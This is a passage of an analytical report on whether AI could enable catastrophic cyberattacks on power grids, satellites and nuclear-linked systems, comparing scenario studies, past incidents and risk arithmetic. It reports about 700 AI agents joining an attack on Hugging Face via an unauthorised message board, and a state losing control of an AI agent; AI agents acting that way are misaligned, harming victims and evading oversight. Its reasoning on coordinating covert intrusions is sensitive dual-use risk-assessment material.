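At GovAI, Van der Merwe worked in the opposite direction, starting from 100 billion dollars of damage, estimating the blackout needed to cause it, and then asking what attackers would have to do to produce that blackout. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the grid study among several analyses of AI misuse that its researchers worked on in 2025, along with others on cybercrime, self-spreading programs and chemical attacks.

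| | Lloyd’s and Cambridge | Tomes | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate losses to insurers and the economy | Find out how the Lloyd's scenario could happen and how AI might help | Decide what the scenario should mean for AI risk assessment |
| Method | Expert-designed attack and an economic model | Comparison with past attacks, tests and accidents | Reasoning back from the damage to the attack |
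| Assumed attack | 50 generators damaged, or 100 in the worst variant | As in the Lloyd's study, plus variants with less physical damage | Dozens to hundreds of targets |
| Blackout | 93 million people, some for weeks | Taken from the Lloyd's study | About 100 million people for roughly a week |
| Damage | $243 billion to $1 trillion | $100 billion or more | $100 billion |
| Conclusion | Improbable but technically possible | Highly improbable in 2024, more feasible as AI improves | Coordination is the main constraint; AI's effect depends on the attacker |

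The three estimates are not independent. Tomes built on the Lloyd's scenario, and he thanks van der Merwe for advice. No public model of the grid is good enough to determine whether losing 50 generators would black out the region. Carnegie Mellon University researchers say that studies of grid attacks often use artificial or outdated network layouts. The studies also simulate reserves and automatic disconnections in different ways, which leads to conflicting results. Most assume normal operation, although the grid may be most vulnerable when it is already under stress.

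### From the size of a blackout to its cost

A seven-day blackout affecting 100 million people means 700 million person-days without power, so damage of 100 billion dollars is about 143 dollars per person-day. The US economy produces roughly 240 dollars per person per day, so the estimate equals about three-fifths of what the affected people would normally produce. This is plausible because some businesses have generators and some lost work can be done later, although spoiled goods and damaged equipment add to the losses.

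Real blackouts give a rough check on the scenarios. On 14 August 2003, a cascading failure cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. One power company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise that they were losing lines. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the official US–Canadian investigation reported estimates of 4 to 10 billion dollars in US losses. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, which Walter says affected around 60 million people. European grid operators attributed the blackout to several technical factors and successive generator disconnections, not to an attack. The Trumpet's *America's Cyber Insecurity* repeats an estimate of 1.8 billion dollars in damage and reports at least eight deaths, but the magazine is a weak source and its explanation of the cause is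 out of date.

The table puts these events on one scale, based on an assumed average outage of one day in 2003 and six hours in Ukraine in 2015. For the middle variant of the Lloyd's study, it uses Tomes's report that operators restore half the supply within three days and 90% within 21 days. If recovery is steady between those points, the average person is without power for almost eight days.

| Event or scenario | People without power | Person-hours | Damage | Damage per person-day |
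|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 1.35 million | No established figure | – |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 60 million | 600 million | $1.8 billion | $72 |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 1.2 billion | $4–10 billion | $80–200 |
| GovAI scenario | 100 million | 16.8 billion | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's scenario, middle variant | 93 million | About 17 billion | $130 billion in direct losses | About $180 |

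GovAI's rate falls within the range from the real blackouts. At the Iberian rate, 100 million people would have to lose power for nearly two weeks to cause 100 billion dollars of damage. At the highest rate for 2003, they would have to lose it for five days. A week is a reasonable middle estimate, although neither blackout lasted long enough to test it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains that economists usually estimate households' losses from what people would pay to avoid an outage, and firms' losses from the work they cannot do. These estimates may be inaccurate for the sixth day of a regional blackout, when hospitals are short of fuel and the water has stopped. The cost per day could rise steeply by then.

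The Lloyd's scenario involves almost the same amount of lost electricity supply as GovAI's. Its much larger total, 544 billion dollars in the middle variant, comes mostly from knock-on effects across the economy over the following five years. The two totals differ mainly because the studies count different things as damage.

The table also supports GovAI's claim that its scenario is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The scenario's 16.8 billion person-hours are about 12,400 times the Ukrainian figure of 1.35 million, but the Ukrainian figure counts customers, and one customer may be a household of several people. With 2.5 people per customer, the ratio falls to about 5,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

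Accidental blackouts have come much closer to the scenario. The Iberian blackout was about 1/28 the size of GovAI's scenario, and the 2003 blackout about 1/14. Both cut power to tens of millions of people. So a grid can fail over a very large area, and the scenario differs from these accidents mainly in how long the power stays off. For an attack to cause 100 billion dollars in damage, preventing a quick recovery is at least as important as causing the collapse.

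The same arithmetic helps explain why GovAI finds a 10-billion-dollar attack qualitatively easier and thinks it may be a more useful threshold for safeguards. At 143 dollars per person-day, 10 billion dollars corresponds to 70 million person-days without power, not far above the 2003 blackout. Attackers might cause that much damage with one very large cascade, without having to stop engineers from restoring power.

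### Two ways to keep the power off

GovAI's two routes to a week-long blackout are damaging critical equipment and sustaining a cascade.

Damaged equipment could keep the power off for a very long time. The usual concern is large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers build many of them to order for a particular site, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a new one at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. The blackout could be shorter, because utilities hold some spares, can move or repair other transformers, and can often send power around a damaged site. To cause a blackout as long as that wait, attackers would have to destroy enough equipment to exhaust these alternatives before operators at other sites disconnected theirs.

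The war in Ukraine gives an idea of how much physical damage a catastrophic blackout would require. Russian missiles and drones damaged or destroyed over two-fifths of the country's crucial high-voltage substations, yet the average household still had electricity for more than half of the last 12 weeks of 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Russia spread its strikes over many weeks and Ukraine rationed the remaining power, so a single coordinated attack might do more. Still, it suggests that a cyberattack that relied on damage alone would have to do harm comparable to that of a bombing campaign, and no well-documented cyberattack has destroyed even one large transformer.

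Attackers could also prolong a blackout without necessarily breaking anything, but they would have to interfere with the restart repeatedly while engineers across the region were looking for them. Crews can disconnect compromised controls and operate equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine. To keep interfering, attackers would have to damage the controls, keep some hidden access, or mislead operators about the state of the grid.

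Tomes describes a combination of the two routes that needs less physical damage. If some equipment has failed and the operators do not know why, they may hesitate to reconnect the rest for fear of destroying it too. Companies have shut down sound equipment because of similar doubts, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. But a pipeline company can wait several days for certainty more easily than a grid operator with millions of people without power. Pressure to take risks would grow every day, and engineers could test the grid one small area at a time.

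Nobody knows how long the restart would take after such an attack. In November 2025, more than 370 organisations responded to a simulated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state in the latest GridEx, a North American exercise held every two years. According to Walter, the report on the exercise concentrated on communication and coordination and did not estimate a restoration time. CISA's *NIAC Catastrophic Power Outage Study*, by the US government's infrastructure advisers, examined a blackout "of a magnitude beyond modern experience", so there was no past case from which to take the duration.

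### Why coordination is the main constraint

GovAI finds no single narrow technical skill, on either route, that attackers lack and that would make the whole attack possible if they had it. The historical record fits this finding. Volt Typhoon has kept hidden access to American utilities for years, Russian attackers have switched off parts of a grid, and the intruders at the Saudi plant reached its safety system. Different groups have therefore managed most of the separate steps at least once, but nobody has combined them against enough large targets to black out a region.

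According to GovAI, attackers seem to lack the operational capacity to coordinate many different capabilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. In 2017, before language models mattered, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly concluded that a grid attack would take months of planning and a team with a broad range of expertise. It counted about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations in the United States. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* argues that this fragmentation has given Americans some extra protection, even though small utilities often can't afford the best security, but that this advantage may soon end.

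Attacking more sites takes more work and also raises the risk of discovery. Suppose attackers need 50 sites to fail at the same moment, and their preparations work at 80% of sites. To have a 97% chance of reaching 50, they must prepare about 70. If the preparations work at only half of the sites, they need about 120. If each operator has an independent 2% chance of discovering the intruders beforehand, as in the earlier example, the chance of staying hidden everywhere is about 24% with 70 sites and 9% with 120. Unreliable methods therefore make discovery more likely, because they force attackers to enter more sites. Several moderate difficulties can together stop a large attack even if no single step is especially hard.

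Attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland on one day in December 2025, so entering dozens of sites is possible. Those sites were small, though, and the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the attacked sites had stopped producing. In GovAI's scenario, the attackers would have to enter sites that matter much more to the grid, have more varied equipment and are probably better defended. Other analysts have modelled far smaller attacks. Even in Murray and colleagues' model of an attack on a large grid by a leading state-backed group, only about a million customers lose power.

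### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

If attackers lack coordination, AI agents might supply it. One person could run thousands of copies of a model, each with some knowledge of networks, software and electrical engineering, instead of recruiting, paying and managing a varied team. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous AI cyberweapons offer a credible path to catastrophe. Sulmeyer similarly predicts that agents will relieve the shortage of experts.

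There is now some evidence that large groups of AI agents can organise themselves to carry out an attack. The Center for AI Safety newsletter covers two investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In one, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and had communicated on an unauthorised message board. That attack targeted one technology company over a few days, whereas an attack on a grid would require months of hidden preparation at many companies, followed by physical effects that the agents could not rehearse on the real equipment.

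The objection is most convincing about labour. Agents could research hundreds of sites at once, keep track of what they found at each and act at an agreed time, which would otherwise require a large human staff. It is less convincing about reliability. In the example with 70 sites, the attackers could tolerate failures at 20% of them because they had prepared spare sites and the failures were independent. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake about a type of equipment. If there is a 20% chance of a mistake that ruins the attack at every site, spare sites do not help. Similar agents may also leave similar traces, so an operator who finds one intrusion can tell others what to look for. A careful attacker could use several models or vary their methods, but someone would then have to manage the differences.

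AI agents are also less useful to attackers once the power is off and crews have disconnected equipment from the network. They might still help attackers choose the equipment that is hardest to repair, which would slow the recovery without any further access. Defenders will also have AI. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites a review that found dozens of cases in which AI improved on existing practice in energy systems, but it remains uncertain whether such improvements would speed up the restart after an attack.

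GovAI's argument still holds despite the objection, but only as a claim about what attackers lack today. Coordination is a weak long-term barrier if it consists mostly of labour and record-keeping, which agents are getting better at, and a stronger one if it depends on judgement about unfamiliar machinery and on staying hidden for months. A useful test would give a group of agents dozens of different simulated utilities, each with its own defenders, and measure how many sites they could keep access to for several months and then disable on the same day. Success at a single simulated site, even a difficult one, would be much weaker evidence about the 100-billion-dollar scenario.

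### Weaker attackers and leading states

Criminals, terrorists and other weaker attackers are held back by a lack of capability, so AI could in principle make a large difference to them. CSIS imagines an attack in 2030 that looks too widespread and well coordinated to be the work of a single adversary, and warns that AI may let terrorist groups or even individuals act on that scale. GovAI counters that an AI that could enable low-skilled people to carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. An AI that can manage a long, secret project across many technical fields would have many uses besides attacking power grids.

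A study by Luca Righetti, summarised in GovAI's annual report, provides a biological comparison for grid attacks. It considers AI systems that help many more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he treats as equivalent to about $100 billion in damage. For grid attacks to add as much expected damage, AI would have to cause an average of one $100 billion attack a year.

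The comparison supports GovAI's ranking of the risks, but it has two weaknesses. Righetti counts deaths, while the grid figure measures economic damage, and a week without power for 100 million people would also kill some of them. AI companies may also protect their models better against misuse in biology than in hacking, where defenders use the same knowledge every day. In that case, attacking the grid could become easier than causing a pandemic, even if a pandemic would do more harm.

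Leading states may already be able to carry out a catastrophic attack on a power grid, and GovAI is unsure what AI would add as long as fear of retaliation deters them. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, says that the United States would respond to such an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Better tools add little in peacetime if a state already has the means to attack and chooses not to use them.

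AI could add more to the risk in a war. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war in which a state would attempt the attack is 2% a year, and that AI raises the attack's chance of success from 10% to 30%. The yearly risk triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, even though AI has not changed anyone's willingness to attack. If the chance of success without AI were already 80%, AI could raise the risk by a quarter at most. GovAI's uncertainty about states is therefore partly uncertainty about how capable they already are.

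Nakasone also raises the possibility that a state secretly enters a food or water system and loses control of an AI agent there, causing an outage the state did not order. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. An agent acting by mistake would be very unlikely to black out 100 million people for a week, since that takes deliberate work at many sites. It could more easily cause a local outage that the victim mistakes for the start of a war. Fear of retaliation would not prevent such an outage, because nobody would have decided to attack.

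## Scenario studies of attacks on satellites and space services

A satellite operator may serve customers across a continent from a single control network, so one intrusion can cause a wide outage. Power grids are somewhat better protected, because attackers would have to enter the networks of dozens of companies to black out a region. It is less clear how much harm a satellite outage would cause, because many of the services that depend on satellites can run without them for a while.

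### How a space system works

Engineers divide a space system into four main segments. The space segment is the satellites. The ground segment is the control centres and antennas that command the satellites and collect their data. The link segment is the radio connections, and the user segment is customers' equipment, such as satellite-internet modems. Lin, Abney and colleagues (2024), in *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, add launch sites and rockets as a fifth. They count an attack on any of the five as a space cyberattack, even if it affects nothing in orbit.

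The most widely used space service is probably GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out its position by comparing the signals from several satellites. Many receivers stay in one place and are used only for the time. Mobile networks use it to synchronise their masts, banks and stock exchanges use it to record the order of transactions, and grid operators use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant places. The European Union, Russia and China run similar systems, so a receiver that can use several of them may keep working if one fails. Armed forces depend on satellites for much more, including early warning of missile launches.

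### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides internet access across Europe. Russia attacked its network on 24 February 2022, about an hour before invading Ukraine. According to *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, published by the satellite's American owner, Viasat, the intruders entered through a remote-access system and reached the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

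The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The network was stable again within days, but many customers stayed offline until they received a new modem. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the time it published its account. More modems than that may have failed, because some recovered through updates sent over the satellite link.

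The attack also affected other infrastructure. The journalist Valentino cites a Johns Hopkins University study that found the wind turbine company Enercon lost remote access to a fifth of its turbines in Germany. Lin and colleagues report that the attack affected the remote monitoring of nearly 6,000 turbines. Neither account mentions a loss of electricity.

Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had impaired the satellite or its supporting ground equipment. The attackers had little reason to do so, since they needed the satellite to carry their commands to the modems. The modems were also easier to disable in bulk, because one management network controlled them all and the same commands worked on each. Taking over a satellite would probably have required more specialised knowledge, and few such takeovers are publicly known. Lin and colleagues list a reported takeover of two NASA satellites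 for several minutes in 2007 and 2008, but other experts dispute that account.

Nine months after the attack, Viasat and outside experts had also not yet agreed on what happened to the modems. Viasat describes a flood of malicious traffic as well as the destructive commands. Gregory Falco, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, told Valentino there was no empirical evidence for the flood. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who took apart one of the disabled modems, suspects the traffic was a diversion.

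No account of the KA-SAT attack mentions AI, but most of the work was the kind that AI now helps with. The attackers had to get into an ordinary computer network and find their way around it, but they did not need to understand a physical process, defeat safety systems or prepare separately for each site. AI could therefore make similar attacks considerably easier. The damage was limited because Viasat could replace the modems and many users had other ways to communicate.

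### Four million scenario prompts

KA-SAT is a single case, and a list of past attacks would miss methods that nobody has tried. Lin and colleagues built a table, the ICARUS matrix, to help people imagine such methods. Its five columns list attackers, motives, methods, victims and the space capabilities affected, with 20 entries in each. A user picks one entry from each of two or more columns and turns the combination into a story. There are 4,084,000 possible combinations.

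Lin and colleagues sketch 42 scenarios. In one, a state-sponsored hacker repeatedly fakes warnings of solar storms until grid operators, who can reduce the load on their equipment before a real storm, learn to ignore them. Other scenarios include attacks on asteroid miners and settlements on Mars. Lin and colleagues think only 12 of the 42 were possible in 2024 or would become possible within five years.

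The matrix gives no probabilities. The study's closing questions include how probable the harm would be, but users have to work that out themselves. The number of combinations doesn't measure risk either, since adding one entry to each column would create over a million new prompts without making any satellite less secure. Some combinations make no sense, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and many entries overlap. AI appears in the matrix as a possible attacker, method and victim, with no estimate of how much it helps attackers.

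The matrix is still useful for finding routes missing from a risk model. To estimate a route's risk, an analyst would need the number of attempts and the probability of each step, as in the chain formula. The table below breaks two general scenarios into links. Its ratings of AI's help are judgements rather than measurements.

| Link | Loss of timing or communications | Collision that creates debris | AI's likely help |
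|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | An attacker who can do without the service | An attacker who accepts danger to everyone's satellites | Little |
| Entry | The network that manages satellites or user equipment | The network that controls satellites or supplies orbital data | Large |
| Knowledge | How the system distributes time or commands | Orbits, manoeuvres and operators' procedures | Moderate |
| Getting past checks | Comparison with other clocks and satellite systems | Comparison with other tracking data and the laws of motion | Some |
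| Physical limits | Backup clocks, spare equipment | Fuel, limited radio contact, the likelihood of a miss | Almost none |
| Lasting harm | An outage that outlasts backups and repairs | Fragments that hit further satellites | Almost none |

### Losing the time signal

Jamming is the simplest way to deny people GPS. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and Lin and colleagues report that cheap illegal jammers have shut down major airports. But a jammer only affects receivers within its range, and AI cannot make a transmitter more powerful, so disrupting a whole country would take a great many jammers. Sending a false signal that receivers accept as real is harder and more expensive than jamming. An intruder in the network that controls the satellites could in principle affect users everywhere, and AI might help most with this kind of attack. However, the US military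 runs that network, and no publicly confirmed attack has disrupted GPS through it.

Important users often have a backup clock that takes over when the satellite signal stops, and how long it lasts depends on its accuracy. Suppose a service fails once its clock is wrong by a millionth of a second. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion will reach that error after about 28 hours, while one that is 100 times more accurate will take nearly four months. Attackers would have to disrupt the signal for longer than the backup lasts, and AI does not make the clock drift faster.

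A slightly wrong satellite time signal can be more dangerous than a lost one, because a receiver can switch to its backup when the signal disappears but may follow a false signal that drifts slowly from the correct time. Operators can detect the drift by comparing the signal with their own clock or with another country's satellites. AI might help an attacker design a false signal with an error too small for these checks to detect, but a smaller error also does less harm.

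Losing the satellite time signal would probably not black out a grid by itself, because generators stay in step through the electrical forces between them. But operators would lose some of their information about the grid, which could matter a great deal if something else went wrong, as in the 2003 blackout.

Many users who lose satellite communications can switch to cables, mobile networks or another satellite company. People in Ukraine used Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of small satellites. Lin and colleagues write that Russia took about two years to disrupt it with any success, partly because the technology was new. AI might shorten such delays by helping attackers analyse unfamiliar equipment. The satellites in such a network are also nearly identical, so a method that works on one might work on all.

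### From false data to a collision

Satellite operators usually know where their own satellites are but rely on others to track everything else. They compare their satellites' paths with public catalogues of orbiting objects and move a satellite if a collision looks likely. Pavur and Martinovic (2019), in *The Cyber-ASAT*, proposed an attack in which someone falsifies a catalogue's entries for debris without accessing any satellite.

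*EphemeriShield* (Graczyk, Voelp and Esteves-Verissimo, 2021) describes how an attacker could use false alarms to make operators move satellites unnecessarily, which uses up fuel, can shorten a satellite's life and may interrupt its service. In a more ambitious version, the attacker tricks several operators into manoeuvres that make a collision with someone else's satellite more likely.

A deliberate collision between satellites would be very difficult to control. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so a ten-metre satellite travels its own length in just over a thousandth of a second. Public orbital data are often wrong by a kilometre or more. An attacker who falsifies the data can therefore raise the very low odds of a collision, but cannot aim one satellite at another.

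As a defence, Graczyk and colleagues suggest a shared catalogue that checks each new entry automatically. The software would calculate where the object should be from its last known orbit and raise a warning if the new entry differed by too much. It could also compare entries from different tracking organisations. They describe only a design and give no test results. A small enough error would pass the check, and a genuine manoeuvre could set off a warning, so people would still have to investigate. Data on objects in low orbit become useless for predictions after about three days, so an attacker would have to keep supplying false entries. AI could help produce consistent ones for many objects, but ordinary software already does the orbital calculations, so AI may help an attacker only modestly.

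An attacker who took control of a satellite would have more influence over its path, but still not much. *Sanctuary lost* (Graczyk, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp, 2021) explains that raising or lowering an orbit takes a reasonable amount of fuel, while tilting it takes far more. Raising a satellite from 500 to 600 kilometres requires a change in speed of about 55 metres a second. Tilting its orbit by ten degrees requires about 1,300, which few satellites have the fuel for. Ground stations also usually lose contact with a satellite in low orbit once it has passed overhead. An intruder would often have to wait for the next pass to correct a mistake, and the operator of the target might move it in the meantime.

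Lin and colleagues think a cyberattack could also create debris by making a satellite explode, for example by overloading its batteries. This would avoid the aiming problem. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of that satellite model and a way to defeat its protections. AI could help the attacker gain that knowledge, much as it might for the controls of a power station.

Few attackers would want to create debris, because it threatens every country's satellites, including their own. Graczyk and colleagues worry about terrorists and states with little stake in space, who may not fear retaliation either. Lin and colleagues raise the same possibility but leave open how such a state would get the necessary expertise. AI could supply some of that expertise, so these are the attackers whose threat it is most likely to change.

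### One collision and a cascade

A collision between two satellites can produce thousands of fragments within moments. In a cascade, also called the Kessler syndrome, fragments destroy more satellites, which produce more fragments, until some orbits become too dangerous to use. A cascade takes years or decades to develop, though popular accounts often treat it and a single collision as the same event. In 2009 a working American satellite hit a dead Russian one and left about 2,000 trackable fragments, but operators have continued to use low orbits.

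Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision produces 2,000 fragments that could each destroy a satellite, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so in a given year. Together they cause 0.04 further collisions a year. If drag from the upper atmosphere brings them down after ten years on average, they cause 0.4 further collisions in total, and the chain usually dies out. In a higher orbit, where they last 50 years on average, they cause two further collisions, each of which produces another 2,000 fragments. The chain then sustains itself, but the first new collision would typically come about 20 years after the original one.

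An attacker could shorten the wait only by causing many collisions at the start. With the same numbers, 100 collisions would lead to about four more in the first year. To cause that many, the attacker would probably need to control a large part of a satellite network and solve the aiming problem. In a similar case among the 42 scenarios, someone hijacks a swarm of small satellites built to clear up debris. Lin and colleagues expect that threat to begin five to 20 years after 2024, since the satellites do not exist yet.

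Collisions would build up slowly at first, giving operators time to move satellites and change their plans, which they would not have in a blackout. But nobody can yet clean up a badly polluted orbit, and fragments in high orbits may stay there for centuries. Once the first collisions had happened, AI would have little effect on how quickly more followed or how long the fragments stayed in orbit.

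### Missing measurements of AI's effect

A search for research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how much AI helps attackers against space systems. The closest test, *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers peaceful work. It gave five AI agent systems 35 planning problems, such as scheduling observations and designing groups of satellites. Separate software checked whether each plan met the mission's timing, geometry and resource constraints. On several types of problem, the best agents came close to the reference scores from conventional planning software or beat them, but they did worse on problems that depended heavily on geometry or design.

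These results suggest that AI agents have some of the knowledge an attacker would need. The results are weak evidence about real attacks, because the agents did not have to break into anything, hide from operators or work with incomplete information. The benchmark dates from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

Researchers lack good facilities for a more direct test. *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (Mattar, Piranda and colleagues, 2025) found few open testbeds for realistic attacks on satellites and no shared measures of how quickly operators detect an attack or recover from it. The paper discusses AI mainly as a defence. Laboratory tests suggest that AI can cut attack detection time by about 40%, but satellites have little spare power or data for running large models.

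Hacking contests could provide a baseline. In 2023, several teams broke into a real satellite in orbit at a competition run by the US military. If organisers set the same tasks for teams with and without AI agents, they could measure how much AI helps attackers break into and control a satellite, but not how much it helps them defeat backup clocks or cause a collision.

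## Scenario studies and war games on nuclear-linked systems

Some satellites warn governments of missile launches, so an attack on them could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. If a government misjudged an intrusion or a false signal and chose to escalate, it could cause a disaster even if the intruder controlled no weapons. Intruders might also target the computers of nuclear power plants, but to cause a disaster there, they would have to make a reactor release radioactive material despite its safety systems.

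### Known intrusions at civil nuclear operators

In January 2003 Slammer, a self-copying program spreading across the internet, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It flooded the plant's network with so much traffic that the computers could not communicate. The display of the reactor's safety readings was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes (NRC, 2003). Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reports that the staff believed a firewall protected the network. The display had an analogue backup that kept working. According to CBS News, operators use the affected computers to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but the regulator does not formally class them as safety equipment. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year, so the failure mattered less than it would have at a running plant.

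In December 2014 attackers targeted Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which ran South Korea's 23 reactors. They sent 5,986 deceptive emails to more than 3,500 employees, according to The Independent. Reactor blueprints and staff records then appeared online, and the company held emergency drills at four plant complexes. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea behind nuke power plant data leakage* (2015) quotes a prosecutor as saying that the 94 leaked items were mostly training material. He said the hackers took them from email accounts and online communities used by current and former officials, and did not directly enter the company's network. 38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024) reports that the attack did not directly affect the plants' controls.

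In September 2019, India's computer emergency team noticed an infected computer at Kudankulam, the country's largest nuclear plant. The computer was connected to the internet for administrative work. The public learned of the infection from social media in late October. Samuel and Sharma (2019), in *Kudankulam*, note that people suspected a connection because one of the plant's reactors had shut down the week before. The shutdown was a coincidence. Plant officials at first insisted that no outsider could reach their systems. The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the operator confirmed the infection a day later but said the computer had no connection to the critical network. The plant still described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack*,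 2019). No evidence contradicts the claim that the systems were air-gapped, but Stuxnet had already crossed an air gap at Natanz.

To release radiation, intruders in an office network would still have to reach the plant's controls, defeat the systems that shut down the reactor and cool its fuel, and keep the staff from intervening until the fuel melted. The containment building would then have to fail. OODA Loop (2003) reports that US rules require plants to isolate safety-related systems or allow them only to send data out. AI could help attackers understand stolen blueprints, but it would be of little use against such one-way connections.

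A long regional blackout may be a more realistic threat to reactors than an intruder at the plant. Nuclear fuel stays hot after a shutdown, and the cooling pumps normally run on power from the grid. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactor cores melted after an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. In a week-long blackout, plants would depend on their diesel generators and perhaps on diesel deliveries, but a meltdown could happen only if these backups failed.

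### How an intrusion could lead to nuclear war

A state uses its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. These systems include early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, and links to missile crews, bombers and submarines. They must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate leader gives the order and never work without that order. The United States has been replacing much of its old analogue equipment with digital systems since 2017, at a cost of over 77 billion dollars.

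In the main scenario, a state in a crisis or conventional war discovers an intrusion, or mistakes a fault or false signal for an attack. It fears that it may soon be unable to retaliate, so it escalates. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes an extreme case in which the state uses a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down. More likely, the state issues nuclear threats or moves its missiles out of their bases, and either step raises the chance of nuclear use later.

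Discovering an intruder usually helps the defender in an attack on a power grid, but in this chain it can start the escalation, so an intruder who gets caught may be more dangerous than one who goes unnoticed. An attacker with AI help who isn't skilled enough to disable anything could still cause alarm.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that a network's operator often cannot distinguish spying from preparation for an attack. Analysing the malicious program takes time, and even if the program can only spy, the same weakness might let in a more harmful one. Acton adds that a state that discovers spying in its nuclear networks knows some of its defences have failed, and it may worry that the intruder has already located its mobile missiles. US agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from years of behaviour, but a government in a nuclear crisis might have only hours to judge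 an intruder's intent.

A state might also believe it is under attack when nobody has targeted its nuclear systems. A program meant for an ordinary military network could accidentally spread into a nuclear one. If a component fails from old age, staff may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible. Leaders may still worry when everything seems to work, because a good cyberattack might leave no visible sign.

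Acton expects Chinese and Russian leaders to react most strongly, because they already fear the United States could destroy their weapons before they can use them. American leaders are more confident that their weapons would survive, but they might take interference with early warning as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. In 2018 the US government said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) considers that threat disproportionate and thinks opponents may dismiss it as a bluff.

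### Shared systems and third parties

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share weapons, bases or support systems, or that non-nuclear weapons threaten nuclear ones. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect nuclear missiles but also help to defend against conventional ones. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* gives Acton's example of a war in Europe in which Russia attacks these satellites to get its conventional missiles past the defences. The attack looks to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

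In his 2019 essay, Acton identifies four trends that make this more likely. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, threaten command systems more than they used to. The United States, and probably China and Russia, rely more on shared systems. The United States has fewer backups because it cut costs after the Cold War. All three countries plan to attack an opponent's command systems in a conventional war. The severity of the danger also depends on nuclear policy. A state that plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones land has more to fear from losing its early warning than one that plans to wait. China appears to be considering a switch to launching before incoming missiles land.

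A third party could also provoke a war between two other states, which analysts call catalytic escalation. During the Cold War, some American strategists worried that China might secretly fire a nuclear missile to start a war between the superpowers. Acton calls that fear absurd because such a war would have hurt China too, but he thinks cyber operations make accidental catalytic escalation plausible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If the United States found an intruder during a crisis with one of them, it might blame that country without enough evidence. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials found hackers in military networks and assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

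Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, is more worried about deliberate provocation. He argues that manipulating two nuclear states is becoming a plausible alternative to acquiring a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, based on his article, describes a scenario in which hackers plant a fake video of generals planning a first strike and the other state's intelligence systems collect it. It also describes a real case from 2016, in which Pakistan's defence minister reacted to a false news story by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan has nuclear weapons too.

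The 2016 case only partly supports Johnson's argument. A minister believed a crude fake, but Israel denied the story and the exchange went no further. In Johnson's invented scenarios, a state goes to war without checking the false information with its own satellites or asking the other government. He accepts that private diplomacy or better detection could prevent this. AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, but they would still have to get past these checks.

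### A war game with 580 players

The chain holds only if leaders who fear for their nuclear weapons will want to act first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and claims the region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

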